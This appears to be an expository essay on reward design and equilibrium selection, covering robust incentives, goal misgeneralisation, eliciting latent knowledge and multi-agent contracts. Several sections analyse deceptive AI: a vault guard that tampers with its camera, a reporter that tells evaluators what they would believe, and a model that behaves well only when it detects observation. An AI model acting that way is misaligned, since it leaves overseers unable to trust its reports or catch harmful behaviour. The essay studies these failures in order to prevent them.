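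Assuming that the agent will break ties in the leader's favor can be risky when she has no spare budget. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent can take a path to a goal worth 3 or a path to a goal worth 2. The leader can add a reward of up to 1 at a point on the second path, and she gains 1 if the agent passes through it. If she adds the full amount, both paths are worth 3 to the agent, so she gets 1 if the tie goes her way and 0 if it doesn't. If she adds less, she gets 0. With a budget of 1.01, she could guarantee getting 1.

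Full implementation doesn't always require a unique best response. When Wu and colleagues remove an obstacle from the grid, each path gains an alternative route that gives the agent the same reward, so no added reward can make a single route uniquely best. But with a budget above 1, the designer can make the two routes through her chosen point better than the other two, and she doesn't mind which of them the agent takes.

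### Planning for near-optimal responses

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, study a leader who prepares for any response that gives the follower a payoff less than δ below his maximum. She chooses the strategy that maximizes her worst-case payoff over these responses. It doesn't matter why the follower's choice is suboptimal. He may have miscalculated, or she may have misjudged his preferences.

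How much this caution reduces the leader's payoff depends on how strongly she can influence the follower. Let g be the largest number such that, for each of the follower's actions, the leader has a strategy that makes that action better for him than any other by at least g. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is less than g, she loses at most δ/g compared with the optimistic solution. With g = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, she loses at most 0.05.

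In the proof, the leader plays her optimistic strategy with probability 1 − δ/g, and otherwise plays a strategy that makes the desired action better for the follower by g. The desired action is then better for him by at least (δ/g) × g = δ overall, so he won't choose any other response. The second strategy lowers her payoff by at most 1, so her expected loss is at most δ/g. The argument fails once δ reaches g, and a slightly larger δ can make her payoff drop suddenly.

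A robust solution exists for every positive δ, provided that responses exactly δ worse than the best response don't count as near-optimal. Efficient algorithms exist for computing the optimistic solution, but with n possible responses, finding a strategy within 1/(2n) of the robust optimum is NP-hard. Using the optimistic strategy instead can be a serious mistake, since Gan and colleagues construct a game where it falls at least 0.25 short of the robust payoff.

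Wu and colleagues apply similar ideas to an agent that plans over many steps. Their leader defends a computer network by placing decoys, and she wants the attacker to pursue one of them instead of a real target. She looks for robust rewards, which she could change slightly in any direction without affecting the attacker's best response. Wu and colleagues use "margin" to mean the total change in the placed rewards that the solution can withstand, rather than a gap in return. They prove that robust rewards exist exactly when the defender can achieve her best optimistic result without spending her whole budget. The result assumes that she can place rewards at the states she wants the attacker to reach. If she cares about something else, such as which route he takes to a decoy, even a solution with a positive margin may leave a harmful tie.

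They compared these rewards with a standard optimistic solution in three simulations. In theory, both give the defender the same probability of diverting the attacker. The table shows the results when the attacker instead picks the response that is worst for the defender among those within 0.000001 of his best payoff.

| | Optimistic prediction | Standard rewards, worst case | Robust rewards, worst case |
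|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 grid | 0.433 | 0.396 | 0.432 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 0.495 | 0.494 | 0.495 |
| Network attack | 0.655 | 0.248 | 0.655 |

The difference grows if the attacker is less precise. In the 6 × 6 grid, when he can fall 0.001 short of his best payoff, the standard rewards guarantee only 0.107, compared with 0.379 for the robust ones. In the network simulation, the robust solution placed rewards totalling 4.0, while the standard one placed 1.2. Wu and colleagues don't penalize the larger total as long as it stays within the budget.

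They also model an attacker who makes random errors. He maximises his reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, weighted by a number τ. The defender then loses at most a fraction

2τ ln|A| / (b(1 − γ))

of her payoff, where b is the gap in return between the attacker's best deterministic policies and the next best. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.001, this is about 3% for b = 1. For b = 0.02, the formula gives more than 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Multiplying all the attacker's rewards by 10 while τ stays fixed makes the bound ten times smaller, as with the grader's fixed noise.

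### The odds of a bad response

Game theorists call this kind of random error a quantal response, and Garrido-Merchán pairs the corresponding equilibrium with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the learner gets a bonus for unpredictability. Developers of language models often use a related objective. They penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the version from before this stage of training. If π₀(y) is the probability that the reference model gives response y, π(y) the new probability, r(y) the reward and β the weight of the penalty, training aims to maximise

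Σ π(y) [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y))].

At the optimum, moving a little probability from a good response to a bad one can't change the objective to first order. The derivative with respect to π(y) is r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β, so this must be the same for both responses. If the good response earns Δ more than the bad one, setting the two derivatives equal and rearranging gives

π(bad)/π(good) = [π₀(bad)/π₀(good)] × exp(−Δ/β).

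The odds of a bad response are therefore the reference odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on Δ/β. The same formula holds for groups of responses if all the good ones earn the same reward and all the bad ones earn Δ less. These are some results for β = 0.1:

| Reference odds, bad to good | Reward gap Δ | Odds after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
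| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

Even perfect training on this objective leaves some probability on every response the reference model might give. A designer who rejects any chance of a bad response therefore can't achieve full implementation this way, unless the reference model never gives one. She has to decide what probability of a bad response she will tolerate. If a model has a 0.007 probability of choosing badly each time, it has about a 50% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent choices.

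To reach a target level of bad responses, the designer needs a reward gap Δ of at least β ln(reference odds/target odds). With β = 0.1 and a target of 1 in 1,000, this is 0.69 if the reference odds are even and 1.15 if they are 100 to 1 in favour of the bad response. She can also multiply the rewards by 10 or divide β by 10, which change the odds in the same way. Either would reduce the 0.82 in the table to about 0.14, but would also let the model move further from the reference. Neither has any effect when Δ = 0, because the odds then equal the reference odds.

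## When can no reward tell a good policy from a bad one?

A designer can widen a margin only if her reward depends on something that the good and bad policies do differently. In the earlier coding example, the reward depends only on the test results, so the general solution and the program that looks up the answers get the same score whether a pass is worth 1 point or 1,000.

The general argument is short. Let x be the record of a training episode, meaning everything the reward can read about it. A policy π and the training environment together determine the probability P_π(x) of each record, and the reward function gives each record a total R(x). The return, summed over all possible records, is

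J(π) = Σ P_π(x) R(x).

If two policies have the same P, they have the same return for every R. This holds for human judges, AI graders and rewards with memory, as long as they use no information outside x. If a judge's scores are noisy, R(x) is the judge's average score for x. Bowling and colleagues also compare policies only by the distribution of histories they produce.

Near ties are limited in a similar way. If R(x) always lies between 0 and B, then for any two policies

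|J(π) − J(π′)| ≤ B·d, where d = ½ Σ |P_π(x) − P_π′(x)|.

The distance d is 0 if every record is equally likely under both policies, and 1 if no record can come from both. The designer reaches the limit by assigning a reward of B to each record that is more likely under the good policy and 0 to the rest. So whenever d is above 0, some reward can separate the two policies, although a single reward may not separate a whole group of good policies from all the bad ones.

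Memory can't help a reward separate policies with identical records, though it can solve the problem that Abel and colleagues found, where everything is visible but a Markov reward can't express what the designer wants. Maskin's theorem is a closer parallel. A mechanism needs an alternative that some agent ranks differently in two states, just as a reward needs a record that two policies produce with different probabilities. Without such a record, the designer has to observe more, for example by reading the program itself, or train in new situations, such as tests whose answers the model can't look up.

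### Situations that training never visits

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent gets past obstacles to reach a coin. In a study published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a version where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agents still got past the obstacles but ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin (recounted in *Institutional AI*, 2026). Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal.

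The reward was correct, since the agent received it for reaching the coin. But when the coin is always at the end, the policies "go to the coin" and "go to the end" produce the same records. So a bigger reward for the coin, a bonus for speed or a penalty for hitting obstacles would have changed both policies' returns by the same amount.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version. They call a set of training situations ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both. If training might produce any policy that is optimal in those situations, it might produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The result doesn't give the probability of this.

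An agent's behaviour outside training can be orderly even when the reward does not determine it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in a maze, so that "go to red things" and "go to crosses" earned the same reward. They then had each agent choose between pairs of objects. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Whether policies tie is therefore a separate question from which of the tied policies training selects.

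The same ambiguity affects developers who infer a reward from data, such as an expert's demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues show how much of the reward remains undetermined even with unlimited data. Demonstrations provide no information about the reward for moves that can't occur in the demonstrator's environment. This is harmless if the learner stays in that environment, but it can matter a great deal when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to room A or room B with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 in either room, and another gives 2 in A and 0 in B. Both average 1, so the same behaviour is optimal under both. If the action always leads to B after deployment, it is worth 1 under the first and 0 under the second.

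Skalse and colleagues prove that when a change of environment alters what an action leads to, demonstrations in the old environment are consistent with any average reward for that action in the new one. The result assumes that rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, as they do in the example. Data from several environments reduces the ambiguity, as moving the coin does.

### How often must the coin move?

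Suppose the coin is worth v and a share q of training levels have it somewhere other than the end. A policy that goes to the coin always earns v. A policy that runs to the end earns v in the usual levels and nothing in the others, or (1 − q)v on average. The gap is

v − (1 − q)v = qv.

If v is 1 and training can stop 0.05 short of the highest return, q must be greater than 5%. At q = 1%, the gap between the two policies' returns is only 0.01, so training may still end with the policy that runs to the end. No other reward with totals between 0 and v would widen the gap, because the two policies produce different records only in the unusual levels, which makes d equal to q. The designer could make the coin worth 10 in those levels alone, and q would then only need to be just over 0.5%, but she would have to know which levels they are. If the agent runs into the coin by accident in a third of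 the unusual levels, the gap shrinks to two thirds of qv.

The calculation also covers only one bad policy. Another policy might find the coin when it is on the ground but ignore it when it is on a high platform, so the designer needs coins in many places.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general form of this calculation. A proxy goal, such as reaching the end, agrees with the true goal in most training levels, but in a share α of them, pursuing the proxy can lower the return by more than C. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop up to ε short of the optimum. If α is no larger than ε, training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. If a share β of deployment levels distinguish the two goals in the same way, this policy loses more than βC in deployment. With α = 0.01, β = 0.9 and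 C = 0.8, it loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.72 in deployment.

### Letting an opponent choose the levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, which is the best return available in a level minus the return the policy gets there. In minimax-regret training, an adversary looks for the mixture of levels with the highest average regret, and the learner tries to minimize this worst case. The policy that runs to the end has no regret when the coin is there and a regret of 1 when it isn't. The adversary would therefore use only levels with a moved coin, in effect raising q to 100%.

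By their second theorem, any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best return on every mixture of the available levels. In their basic setting the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has zero regret. A policy within ε of this optimum has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture, including the one in deployment. The converse also holds, so only policies that pass the minimax test give this guarantee for every mixture. If the designer accepts any policy that does nearly as well as possible on every mixture, the training objective achieves full implementation even when training only gets within ε of the optimum.

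The guarantee weakens when the agent can't see everything. Suppose two mazes look identical, with cheese worth 1 behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and the agent can open only one door. No policy can guarantee a regret below 0.5. Since the adversary can always produce this much regret, the learner gains nothing by reducing its regret below 0.5 in other mazes, even where zero is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined version of the criterion could deal with this.

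They tested the idea in three small simulated mazes. The table shows how often the revealing levels had to appear for the agent to learn the intended goal under ordinary training, which samples levels from a fixed mixture.

| | Usual levels | Revealing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
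| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In the last maze, the agent needs keys to open chests, and the unintended behaviour is to collect more keys than it can use. Langosco and colleagues found that a share of 2% was enough in CoinRun. The required share therefore varies too much between environments for a designer to reuse a figure from one in another.

The adversarial methods usually needed fewer revealing levels. One replays levels where the agent's regret seems high, and another, ACCEL, also edits those levels to make similar ones. With cheese in the corner, all the adversarial methods learned the intended goal when only 1% of the levels were revealing. Given the exact best return for each level, ACCEL succeeded in all three mazes at every nonzero share of revealing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000. If its edits could create revealing levels, it could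 succeed even when the original mixture contained none.

In practice, nobody knows the exact best return in a level. The usual estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved there, which is too low if the agent has never done well in that level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report an estimate that identifies challenging levels better, especially in larger environments. They aim to improve performance in unfamiliar levels generally, not to prevent goal misgeneralisation.

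The theorem also assumes that the developer can train on the revealing levels and reward the right behaviour in them, which is easy when she can see where the cheese is.

### What the evaluator can't see

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system considers many plans, predicts what the camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. But a plan that tampers with the camera could look as good as one that stops a thief. To predict the video correctly, the system must in some sense have worked out that the camera no longer shows the room. The developers therefore train an extra part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

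Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters. The direct translator reports what the system has worked out. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. If the developers train only on simple cases where people are sure of the truth, both reporters give the same answers and earn the same score. They disagree when a plan is too sophisticated for people to see through, because the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

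The developers can't solve this by adding difficult cases to the training set, as they could with the coin, because they don't know the right answers. Suppose they add 100 videos that all look normal, although the diamond is missing in 10 of them. The truthful reporter answers "no" to those 10. Another reporter answers "no" to 10% of the videos at random, and on average catches only one of the 10 thefts. Someone who has only the videos and the answers sees both reporters answer "no" to a tenth of the videos, with no visible pattern. The two records have the same distribution, so no reward based on them can favour the truthful reporter.

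The same trick defeats a proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A reporter can use the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose one of the possible worlds that fit the video, then describe that world. Its answers then vary without being informative.

Inspecting the vault would provide the missing observation. Suppose the developers open it after a random 5% of the 100 cases and give a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The truthful reporter earns 0.05 per case on average, and one that always says "yes" earns 0.045. The gap of 0.005 is the share of cases they inspect times the share in which the diamond is missing. As with the coin, the gap must exceed the amount by which training may fall short. The system must also be unable to fool the inspection.

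Friedl and colleagues analyse the problem using diagrams of what causes what and who observes what. They call an answer honest if it is the value the system considers most likely. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, then, under their assumptions, every system that always maximises its reward repeats those mistakes. Answering honestly then earns less reward than simulating the evaluator, so the reward doesn't achieve even partial implementation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

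If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, an honest policy and one that simulates the evaluator earn the same reward in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may then produce the simulator if the method doesn't favour any of the highest-scoring policies over the others. A method that favours honest policies for reasons other than reward, or that uses information about a system's internal workings as well as its answers, could still produce an honest policy.

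They also note a difference from mechanism design. A bidder in an auction has a reason to be truthful because the auctioneer hands over the item. A deployed language model may get no reward for an honest answer, so its honesty has to carry over from training. Even a strictly proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only where someone eventually learns the result and rewards the answer accordingly.

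### Good behaviour only under observation

A policy may also behave well whenever it detects that someone is observing it, and badly otherwise. The worst case in *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a model that behaves just like an aligned one in training and actively pursues harmful goals once deployed. If such a policy detects observation perfectly, its training records match a good policy's, because every training episode is observed. Adding new levels doesn't help, because the policy detects observation there too.

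A policy that responds to cues found only in tests, such as implausible company names, would have the same effect even without beliefs in a human sense.

Detection errors make a bad policy earn less reward than a good one. Suppose the system mistakes a share m of training episodes for unobserved ones, and loses c in reward in each of them by behaving badly. The gap in average reward is mc, by the same calculation as for the coin. If m is 0.001 and c is 1, the gap is 0.001, and it shrinks as the system gets better at recognising tests. The developer can increase m by making tests resemble real use. She can also record a random sample of real use and train on it later, if the system can't tell which episodes she will sample. Both methods require her to recognise the bad behaviour when she sees it.

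### Is the standard useless for training?

Training can't include every situation, so a critic can always describe a bad policy that behaves like a good one in training and differently elsewhere. AISI makes a similar point that infinitely many functions can fit the same training data but differ on other inputs. If full implementation requires that no such policy exist, every reward fails, and the standard can't help a developer choose between rewards.

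The objection succeeds against a standard that covers every conceivable situation. But a developer can state which situations and behaviours she means, just as economists' theorems cover only a stated set of possible states. The minimax-regret theorem, for example, covers every mixture of a given set of levels. This guarantee is substantial for a maze but much less useful for an assistant whose users may ask it to do almost anything, because nobody can list all the situations it might face.

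A developer can also use the limit to decide what to work on. If she is worried about an agent that runs to the end of the level, she needs levels with the coin elsewhere. For a missing diamond, she needs to inspect the vault, and for a model that recognises tests, she needs tests that it can't recognise. Increasing a penalty is usually easier than making these changes, but it achieves nothing while the good and bad policies produce the same records.

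Christiano and colleagues doubt that better measurement will always be enough. They favour installing many independent sensors, but think a sufficiently sophisticated system might get around them. They think it would be dangerous to rely on adding ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it. They would prefer a training method that finds the truthful reporter even when both reporters earn the same reward. Such a method would have to use something other than the reward, such as the network's structure or a preference for certain kinds of computation.

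## What does it cost to rule out bad equilibria in a team?

If a designer can observe the difference between a good policy and a bad one, she can always give a single learner more reward for the good one. In a team this may not be enough, because what one agent gains by behaving well depends on what the others do. Economists studied this problem in the 1980s, when they worked out how a principal should pay several agents whose efforts she can't see.

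In 1984, Joel Demski and David Sappington, and separately Dilip Mookherjee, noticed that the cheapest contract that makes the intended behaviour an equilibrium often has another equilibrium that the agents may prefer. Suppose two salespeople work in districts where demand tends to rise and fall together, and their manager can see sales but not demand. If only one slacks, his low sales look suspicious next to his colleague's. If both slack when demand is high, their sales match and the manager concludes that demand was low.

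Demski and Sappington suggested paying one agent enough to make the intended behaviour best for him whatever the other agent does, which costs the principal money. Ma, Moore and Turnbull (1988), in *Stopping agents from "cheating"*, found a remedy that costs nothing. The principal offers one agent some extra output levels, and by choosing one he signals how much the other is cheating. The payments leave only the intended equilibrium. The extra options work even though no one uses them in equilibrium, like the whistle-blower's reward in Maskin's theorem.

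### Two workers and a bonus for success

That remedy needs an agent who can tell the principal something about his colleague. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2004) considers a team where the principal learns only whether the project succeeds. Suppose two workers each decide whether to work, at a personal cost of 1. The project succeeds with probability 0.3 if neither works, 0.5 if one works and 0.9 if both do. The principal promises each worker a bonus if the project succeeds.

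If his colleague works, a worker raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 by working too. His effort costs him 1, so a bonus of 2.5 is just enough to make him willing to work, since 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. But if his colleague shirks, his work raises the chance of success only from 0.3 to 0.5, and he needs a bonus of 5. With bonuses of 2.5 each, joint work and joint shirking are therefore both equilibria. Both workers would be better off working, since each expects 0.9 × 2.5 − 1 = 1.25 from joint work and 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 from joint shirking.

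To rule out joint shirking, the principal must offer at least one worker more than 5, because otherwise neither would work if the other shirked. That worker then works whatever his colleague does. The colleague can work this out, so just over 2.5 is enough for him. The total bonus rises from 5 to just over 7.5, and two identical workers get very different amounts. If their costs differ slightly, say 1 and 1.01, the cheapest scheme gives just over 2.525 to the worker with the higher cost and just over 5, almost twice as much, to the other.

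The extra expense can make the bonuses not worth offering. Suppose success is worth 10 to the principal. If she offers each agent a bonus of 2.5 and both work, she expects a profit of 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 4.5. With total bonuses of 7.5 she expects 2.25, less than the 3 she would get by offering no bonuses.

She could also accept some risk of joint shirking. If both workers get a bonus b, a worker who thinks his colleague will work with probability q raises the chance of success by 0.2 + 0.2q. He gains by working if q is greater than 5/b − 1:

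| Bonus for each worker | Total | Works if he thinks his colleague's chance of working is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2.60 | 5.20 | 92% |
| 3.00 | 6.00 | 67% |
| 3.33 | 6.67 | 50% |
| 4.00 | 8.00 | 25% |
| 5.00 | 10.00 | 0% |

With bonuses of 2.60, a worker needs to be almost certain that his colleague will work too. Both prefer joint work, which gives them some reason for confidence, but not necessarily that much.

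The chain of reasoning is necessary only because each worker's effort makes the other's more valuable. Suppose instead that the success probabilities are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. A lone worker adds 0.4 and a second adds 0.2, so each needs a bonus of 5 to work alongside the other but only 2.5 to work alone. Bonuses just over 5 make working best whatever the colleague does, so full implementation costs essentially no more than partial implementation in this team.

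### Divide and conquer

A principal who trades with several agents can use the same chain. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studies what happens when the principal can't steer the agents to her preferred equilibrium, or can't offer them different terms. The outcome depends on whether an agent becomes more or less eager to trade when the others trade more.

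Suppose a firm runs a messaging service with two potential users. Before any fee, joining is worth 3 to each if both join and −1 to a user who joins alone. If the firm can count on both joining, it charges each just under 3 and collects almost 6. If it has to rule out the equilibrium where nobody joins, it can pay one user just over 1, so that joining is worthwhile even alone, then charge the other just under 3 and keep almost 2. If it must also offer both users the same terms, it has to pay each more than 1, and the service loses money.

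Chan (2025), in *Weight-Ranked Divide-and-Conquer Contracts*, proves that divide-and-conquer offers are optimal even under many assumptions less pessimistic than the worst equilibrium. He studies games where a single function, called a potential, tracks every agent's gain from changing his action, up to a weight for each agent. The offers are optimal under any rule for selecting equilibria that is worse for the principal than choosing the one with the highest potential. In the messaging example with equal fees, each user under the highest-potential rule acts as if the other is equally likely to join or not. A user then joins at any fee below 1, so the firm collects almost 2, the same as from divide and conquer.

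Chan also notes that the problem mostly disappears if the principal can make one agent's terms depend on what the others do. The firm could charge each user just under 3 if the other joins, and pay him just over 1 if the other doesn't. Joining is then always best, so both users join, and the firm collects almost 6 without having to pay any compensation.

### Hiding who goes first

Winter assumes that both workers know both bonuses. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) shows that private offers can cost the principal less. Suppose worker 1 gets a bonus of just over 5 or just over 2.5, with equal probability, and worker 2 knows the odds but not the result. Worker 2 can be sure that worker 1 works at least half the time, so a bonus of just over 3.33 is enough to make worker 2 work. Worker 1 knows this, so worker 1 works even for the lower bonus. The expected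 total is 3.75 + 3.33, or about 7.08.

The principal can do better by making both workers uncertain about which of them is the leader. She secretly picks the leader and draws a number from 1 to m, then tells the leader this number and the follower the next number up. A worker told 1 must be the leader and gets just over 5. A worker told m + 1 must be the follower and gets just over 2.5. A worker told any other number thinks the two roles are equally likely and gets just over 3.33.

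A worker with number 1 works whatever his colleague does. A worker with number 2 then works because there is an even chance that his colleague has number 1, and the same reasoning applies to each number up to m + 1. As m grows, the total approaches 6.67 and identical workers nearly always get the same bonus. Joint work is the only rationalizable outcome as well as the only equilibrium, so the workers don't need to guess each other's plans correctly.

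With m = 100, however, the argument takes 101 steps. Halac and colleagues note the scheme's resemblance to Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism. Like that mechanism, it could fail if people stop reasoning after three or four rounds. It also saves nothing if workers can show each other their contracts, which Halac and colleagues suggest is one reason firms discourage employees from discussing pay.

### Unique and strict equilibria in Markov games

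A Markov game extends a Markov decision process to several players, whose combined actions determine the rewards and the next state. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies games where one player's gain is the other's loss. The designer changes the rewards as little as possible to make a target pair of strategies the only equilibrium.

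For the target to be the only equilibrium in a single-stage game, all the actions a player uses in it must earn the same against the other player's target strategy, and unused actions must earn strictly less. The equations that set the used actions' payoffs equal must also have only one solution. Suitable rewards exist if and only if both players use the same number of actions and the average payoff the designer wants lies strictly inside the permitted range of rewards. For instance, if player 1 mixes two actions while player 2 always takes one, player 1 could change the mixture slightly and still be in equilibrium. The researchers' algorithm first solves an easier optimisation problem that leaves out the single-solution requirement, then adds a tiny random change to the rewards that almost surely satisfies it.

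An opponent can therefore make a randomised policy the only stable one, which no Markov reward can do for a single learner. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who favours rock will lose to paper, so the only equilibrium is for both players to play each action a third of the time. But this equilibrium is not strict, because always playing rock against an opponent who mixes evenly earns just as much as mixing.

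McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria*, instead look for rewards that leave any player who deviates alone strictly worse off. Nobody can randomise in a strict Nash equilibrium. More behaviour is possible if a mediator draws a combination of actions and privately tells each player which action to take, as a traffic light does. Players can have a strict incentive to obey when each recommendation gives them different information about the others. A driver with a green light knows the cross traffic has a red one, so he has reason to go. The researchers give quick tests for whether suitable rewards exist, and linear programs that find the best ones when rewards must stay within fixed limits.

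A strict equilibrium may not be the only equilibrium. With bonuses of 3 each in Winter's team, a worker loses 0.2 by shirking alone and 0.4 by working alone, so joint work and joint shirking are both strict equilibria. McMahan and colleagues rely on the designer to announce the target, and agents can then check that following it is best if the others do. This is the focal-point defence again, but it is stronger here because obedience is strictly better. However, an announcement has no effect on learners that don't receive it or don't expect others to follow it.

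### Finding one good equilibrium or checking them all

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints*, compare how hard it is to make at least one equilibrium good with how hard it is to make every equilibrium good. In their example, two robots carry parcels between opposite corners of a small grid. Each has two equally short routes, and the robots may collide if both go through the same middle square. Some equilibria are safe, but in others the robots meet again and again. Adding 1 to one robot's reward for each delivery by the lower route, and to the other's for each delivery by the upper route, removes all the dangerous equilibria. The bonus does this easily here because the robots were indifferent between the routes.

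In general, the designer has a fixed budget and a rule about long-run behaviour. Gutierrez and colleagues write these rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements like "the robots eventually stop meeting", or in a simpler fragment of it called GR(1). For GR(1), deciding whether some rewards produce at least one good equilibrium is NP-complete. Deciding whether some rewards make every equilibrium good is in Σ₂ᴾ, a class that computer scientists believe is harder. To prove that one good equilibrium is possible, it is enough to present the rewards and the equilibrium, but full implementation also requires showing that no bad equilibrium exists. With the full logic, both problems are PSPACE-complete, so by this measure they are equally hard.

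The result also depends on what the designer can promise. In k-implementation, which Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, an outsider promises payments that may depend on everyone's actions, and k is the most he may have to pay when players avoid dominated strategies. He can implement any Nash equilibrium without randomisation at zero cost. In Winter's team with bonuses of 2.51 each, the principal could promise an extra 0.51 to anyone who works while the other shirks. Working is then always best, so both work and nobody collects the extra payment. Winter's principal can't see who worked, so she pays about 2.5 more than she would under this scheme.

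Finding the cheapest promises is harder when the designer would accept several strategies. Chen, Layegh Khavidaki and colleagues (2023), in *Game Implementation*, prove that the problem is NP-hard even with two players and a budget of zero. The hard part is choosing which acceptable strategy should dominate each unacceptable one, because a promise that costs nothing under one choice may have to be paid under another. In Banihashem and colleagues' work, the designer faces a similar choice among admissible policies with just one learner.

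### Guarantees for the worst equilibrium

Many teams have more options than working or shirking, and bad equilibria can then appear even when extra actions bring diminishing returns. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, give an example that illustrates this. Agent 1 can do a light job at a cost of 0.1 or a thorough one at a cost of 0.24. Agent 2 can add a check, whose cost we can set at 0.001. A success is worth 1 to the principal, and these are its probabilities:

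| | No check | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No job | 0 | 0.25 |
| Light job | 0.4375 | 0.5625 |
| Thorough job | 0.75 | 1 |

Agent 1 could also do both jobs, but this is never worthwhile here. Suppose the principal offers agent 1 just over 32% of the value of a success and agent 2 just over 0.4%. The thorough job and the check form an equilibrium, which gives the principal about 0.68. But there is a second equilibrium, in which agent 1 does the light job, agent 2 doesn't check, and the principal gets about 0.30. Agent 1 prefers the light job when agent 2 doesn't check, and agent 2 doesn't check because a check after a light job raises the chance of success by only 0.125. The principal can eliminate the second equilibrium by raising agent 2's share to just over 0.8%, which makes the check worthwhile whatever agent 1 does.

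Raising pay this way works more generally. Let f(S) be the probability of success when the agents take the set of actions S. Suppose that, under some shares, no agent would gain by dropping any of its actions in S. If the principal doubles every share and adds a tiny amount, every equilibrium has a success probability of at least f(S)/2. Dütting and colleagues call this the Doubling Lemma.

To see why, take an equilibrium S′ under the doubled shares. Write S_i for agent i's part of S and S_−i for everyone else's. Agent i's original share made S_i worth its cost in S, but twice that share doesn't persuade it to add S_i to S′. So S_i must be at most half as useful there:

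f(S′ ∪ S_i) − f(S′) ≤ ½[f(S) − f(S_−i)].

With diminishing returns, the left sides sum over all agents to at least f(S) − f(S′) and the right sides to at most f(S)/2, so f(S′) is at least f(S)/2.

If the original shares total 20%, doubling them leaves the principal with 60% instead of 80%. Her profit in the worst equilibrium is at least 0.6 × ½ = 0.3 times f(S), compared with 0.8 times f(S) if the agents had taken S at the original shares. Dütting and colleagues use the lemma to find, in polynomial time, a contract that gives the principal at least a constant fraction of the best possible profit in every equilibrium. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to coarse correlated equilibria, a broader class that includes the long-run results of many learning methods.

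This is full implementation if the principal accepts any result above that fraction, which may be small. The guarantee fails for a somewhat wider class of projects, called XOS, where the value of a set of actions is the highest of several simple sums, for example when a team can follow any of several plans.

When actions reinforce one another, even the optimistic problem, in which the principal recommends the equilibrium she likes best, can be intractable. Ezra, Feldman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* that with just two agents and complementary actions, no efficient deterministic algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best profit unless P = NP. The difficulty comes from the number of contracts to consider. For a fixed contract, finding the best equilibrium is easy, because one can start with every agent taking every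 action and let them drop actions until nobody wants to change.

Running the same idea in reverse tests for full implementation. Everyone starts idle, and each agent responds in turn. In Winter's team, bonuses of 2.6 each leave both workers idle, but with bonuses of 5.1 and 2.6, the first worker starts working and the second follows. When actions are complementary, this procedure finds the equilibrium with the least effort, so if it ends with everyone working, there is no worse equilibrium.

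### When the payment is only a number

Winter's principal pays bonuses out of the project's revenue, but a developer can give two AI agents a reward of 5.1 each without spending anything. The developer therefore doesn't need to minimize the total reward, reward identical agents unequally or hide their ranks. She also doesn't need to know the exact success probabilities, since she can set the reward well above the minimum.

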